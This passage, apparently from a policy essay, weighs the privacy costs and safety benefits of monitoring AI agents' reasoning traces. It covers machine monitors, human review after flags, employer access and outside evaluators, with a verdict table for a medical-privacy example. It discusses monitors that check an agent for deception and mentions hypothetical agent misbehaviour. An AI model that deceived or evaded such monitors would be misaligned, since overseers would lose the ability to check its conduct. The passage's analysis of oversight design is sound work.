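Monitoring can also protect the user. Anthropic reports that some misuse of its models involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without watching traffic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that people often consider monitoring an essential part of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

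These are good reasons to keep traces readable, but they don't show that people should routinely read them. A court can order a bank to open its books without any official having read every customer's account. Accountability requires that someone with a good reason can read the trace. Finding the cases that deserve attention requires broad reading, but a machine can do most of it.

Outside evaluators would check whether a model's reasoning traces are legible, whether they reflect its actual reasoning and whether monitors catch harm. They can do this with traces from standard tests, which need not contain customers' data. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, on clear terms. METR has already received raw traces from developers in a pilot, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access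 where that is proportionate.

### Objections to monitoring them

One objection is that monitoring spreads to other purposes. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie discusses the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN receives about 4 million reports a year and reads almost none of them, but agents of ICE, the immigration and customs agency, search the database about a million times a year.

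ICE also investigates smuggling and money laundering, so those queries may serve the reports' original purpose. The example still shows how a store of suspicions that nobody had time to read can become useful to others once it is searchable. A provider that keeps 10,000 false flags for two years has a small store of this kind. A policy that limits what a monitor is used for helps, but deleting dismissed flags helps more, because nobody can put a deleted record to a new use.

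Another objection, which Open Rights Group made about automated surveillance, is that people hold back when they know they are being watched. They might avoid asking an embarrassing question or refuse to connect a calendar. Providers' only remedy is to make the monitoring narrow enough that an honest description of it does not alarm users. Keeping the monitor secret would deny users the chance to accept or refuse it. It is an open question how much monitoring would reduce candour, and people might hold back even more from agents that nobody checked.

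Monitoring also exposes people who never used the assistant. If each wrongly flagged session in the example mentioned five other people, reviewers would see facts about 50,000 people because of the 10,000 false alarms. With the extra automated pass, the number would be 500. Monitoring also protects some outsiders from harmful sessions, but a colleague whose sick leave a reviewer reads about is rarely one of them.

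The false alarms also affect what a provider may do with a flag. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* cautions that its detections are not evidence of harm to any individual and should not be used to judge particular users. In the example, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so a provider that suspended accounts because of a flag alone would punish mostly innocent people.

### Scanning private messages as a precedent

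People have had a similar argument about private messages and photos. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Critics warned that governments could demand the same check for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for such abuse.

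A trace monitor resembles these schemes in that software examines everyone's private material to find a few wrongdoers, and whoever runs it can add to the list of things it looks for. The monitor is easier to defend for two reasons. First, scanning undermines an end-to-end encrypted messaging service's promise that the company cannot read the messages, whereas a hosted model has to process the text to work, so there is usually no such promise to break. Second, the messaging company carries other people's words, while the provider's own model writes the trace and takes the action, so a provider checking its agent is in some ways like a firm supervising its staff.

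Other differences weaken the case for the monitor. Apple's software would have compared photos with a fixed list, but a trace monitor has to judge meaning, which makes errors harder to control. A trace can also contain conclusions that the user never wrote or sent to anyone.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning is comparable to supervising staff only when the monitor checks for misbehaviour by the agent. If it checks for crimes by the user, the provider is much more like the messaging company, and the objections to scanning messages apply almost as strongly. A provider should therefore keep the two purposes separate and justify each on its own, even if one model could serve both.

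### Verdicts on the chemotherapy example

In one case, the employee subscribes to the assistant privately, and the provider's monitor reads the reasoning trace to check whether the agent is misbehaving. Under Nissenbaum's test, there is a presumption against this flow, and the interests, values and purposes at stake give reasons for and against allowing it.

The restrictions above weaken the objections to monitoring. The employee loses little if the monitor produces only a verdict and keeps no text. The provider can give up some of its advantage by publishing what the monitor looks for. If neither the employer nor the provider's staff can browse what the monitor reads, patients have little reason to fear exposure.

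The flow to the monitor is therefore acceptable, but only within narrow limits. Most of the damage a travel assistant could do would show in its actions, so the provider should watch those first and have the monitor read the trace only when the actions look odd.

Sharing the reasoning with a human reviewer requires more safeguards. Suppose a monitor looking for deception flags the sentence "The travel desk does not need the reason." The assistant was being discreet, but the monitor could classify this as concealment. A second automated check might dismiss the flag. If it doesn't, a reviewer can read the redacted line "[HEALTH] on Tuesday, so the employee cannot fly" and close the case without learning what the illness is. Opening the full trace at the start would reveal someone's cancer to the reviewer without benefiting anyone. Sharing the redacted text is acceptable after the second check,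 as long as the provider logs the reviewer's access and then deletes the trace.

Changing one feature of the monitor's flow at a time gives these verdicts.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Machine reader, safety purpose, private subscription | Acceptable, within limits |
| Human reader instead, without a flag | Not acceptable |
| Product improvement instead of safety | Only if the employee opts in |
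| Employer's monitor instead of the provider's | Not acceptable if the employer can see the trace |

If a person reads reasoning that hasn't been flagged, the employee suffers the full loss of privacy from a stranger knowing their information, while the chance of finding harm is about one in 100,000 using the illustrative numbers.

If the provider reads the reasoning to improve its product, only the purpose changes, but most of the justification is lost. The employee no longer gets protection in return, and the provider can learn from other material, including synthetic sessions and those of users who volunteer. Even if the employee opted in, that consent would not cover a parent's appointment in the employee's calendar. Survey respondents rated these purposes almost alike, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about interests and contexts rather than on measured preferences.

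The case for limiting access is clearest for employers. An employer that learns of an employee's cancer diagnosis from a reasoning trace, without consent, is in the same position as one told by the doctor's office, and the employee could lose a promotion over it. Having a machine read the traces first helps only if nobody at the firm can open the ones it flags. The firm has a legitimate interest in knowing when its agents go wrong, but an alert such as "the agent tried to send a calendar to an outside address" would meet that interest without revealing the trace.

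Employers also receive summaries of how staff use these tools. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) introduces reports that show a company what work staff are doing with Claude and where. A line about trips rearranged around medical appointments would be harmless in a report on a department of 500, but in a report on a team of four it could identify the employee as surely as the trace would. Reports of this kind therefore need a minimum group size, like the one Anthropic Insights has.
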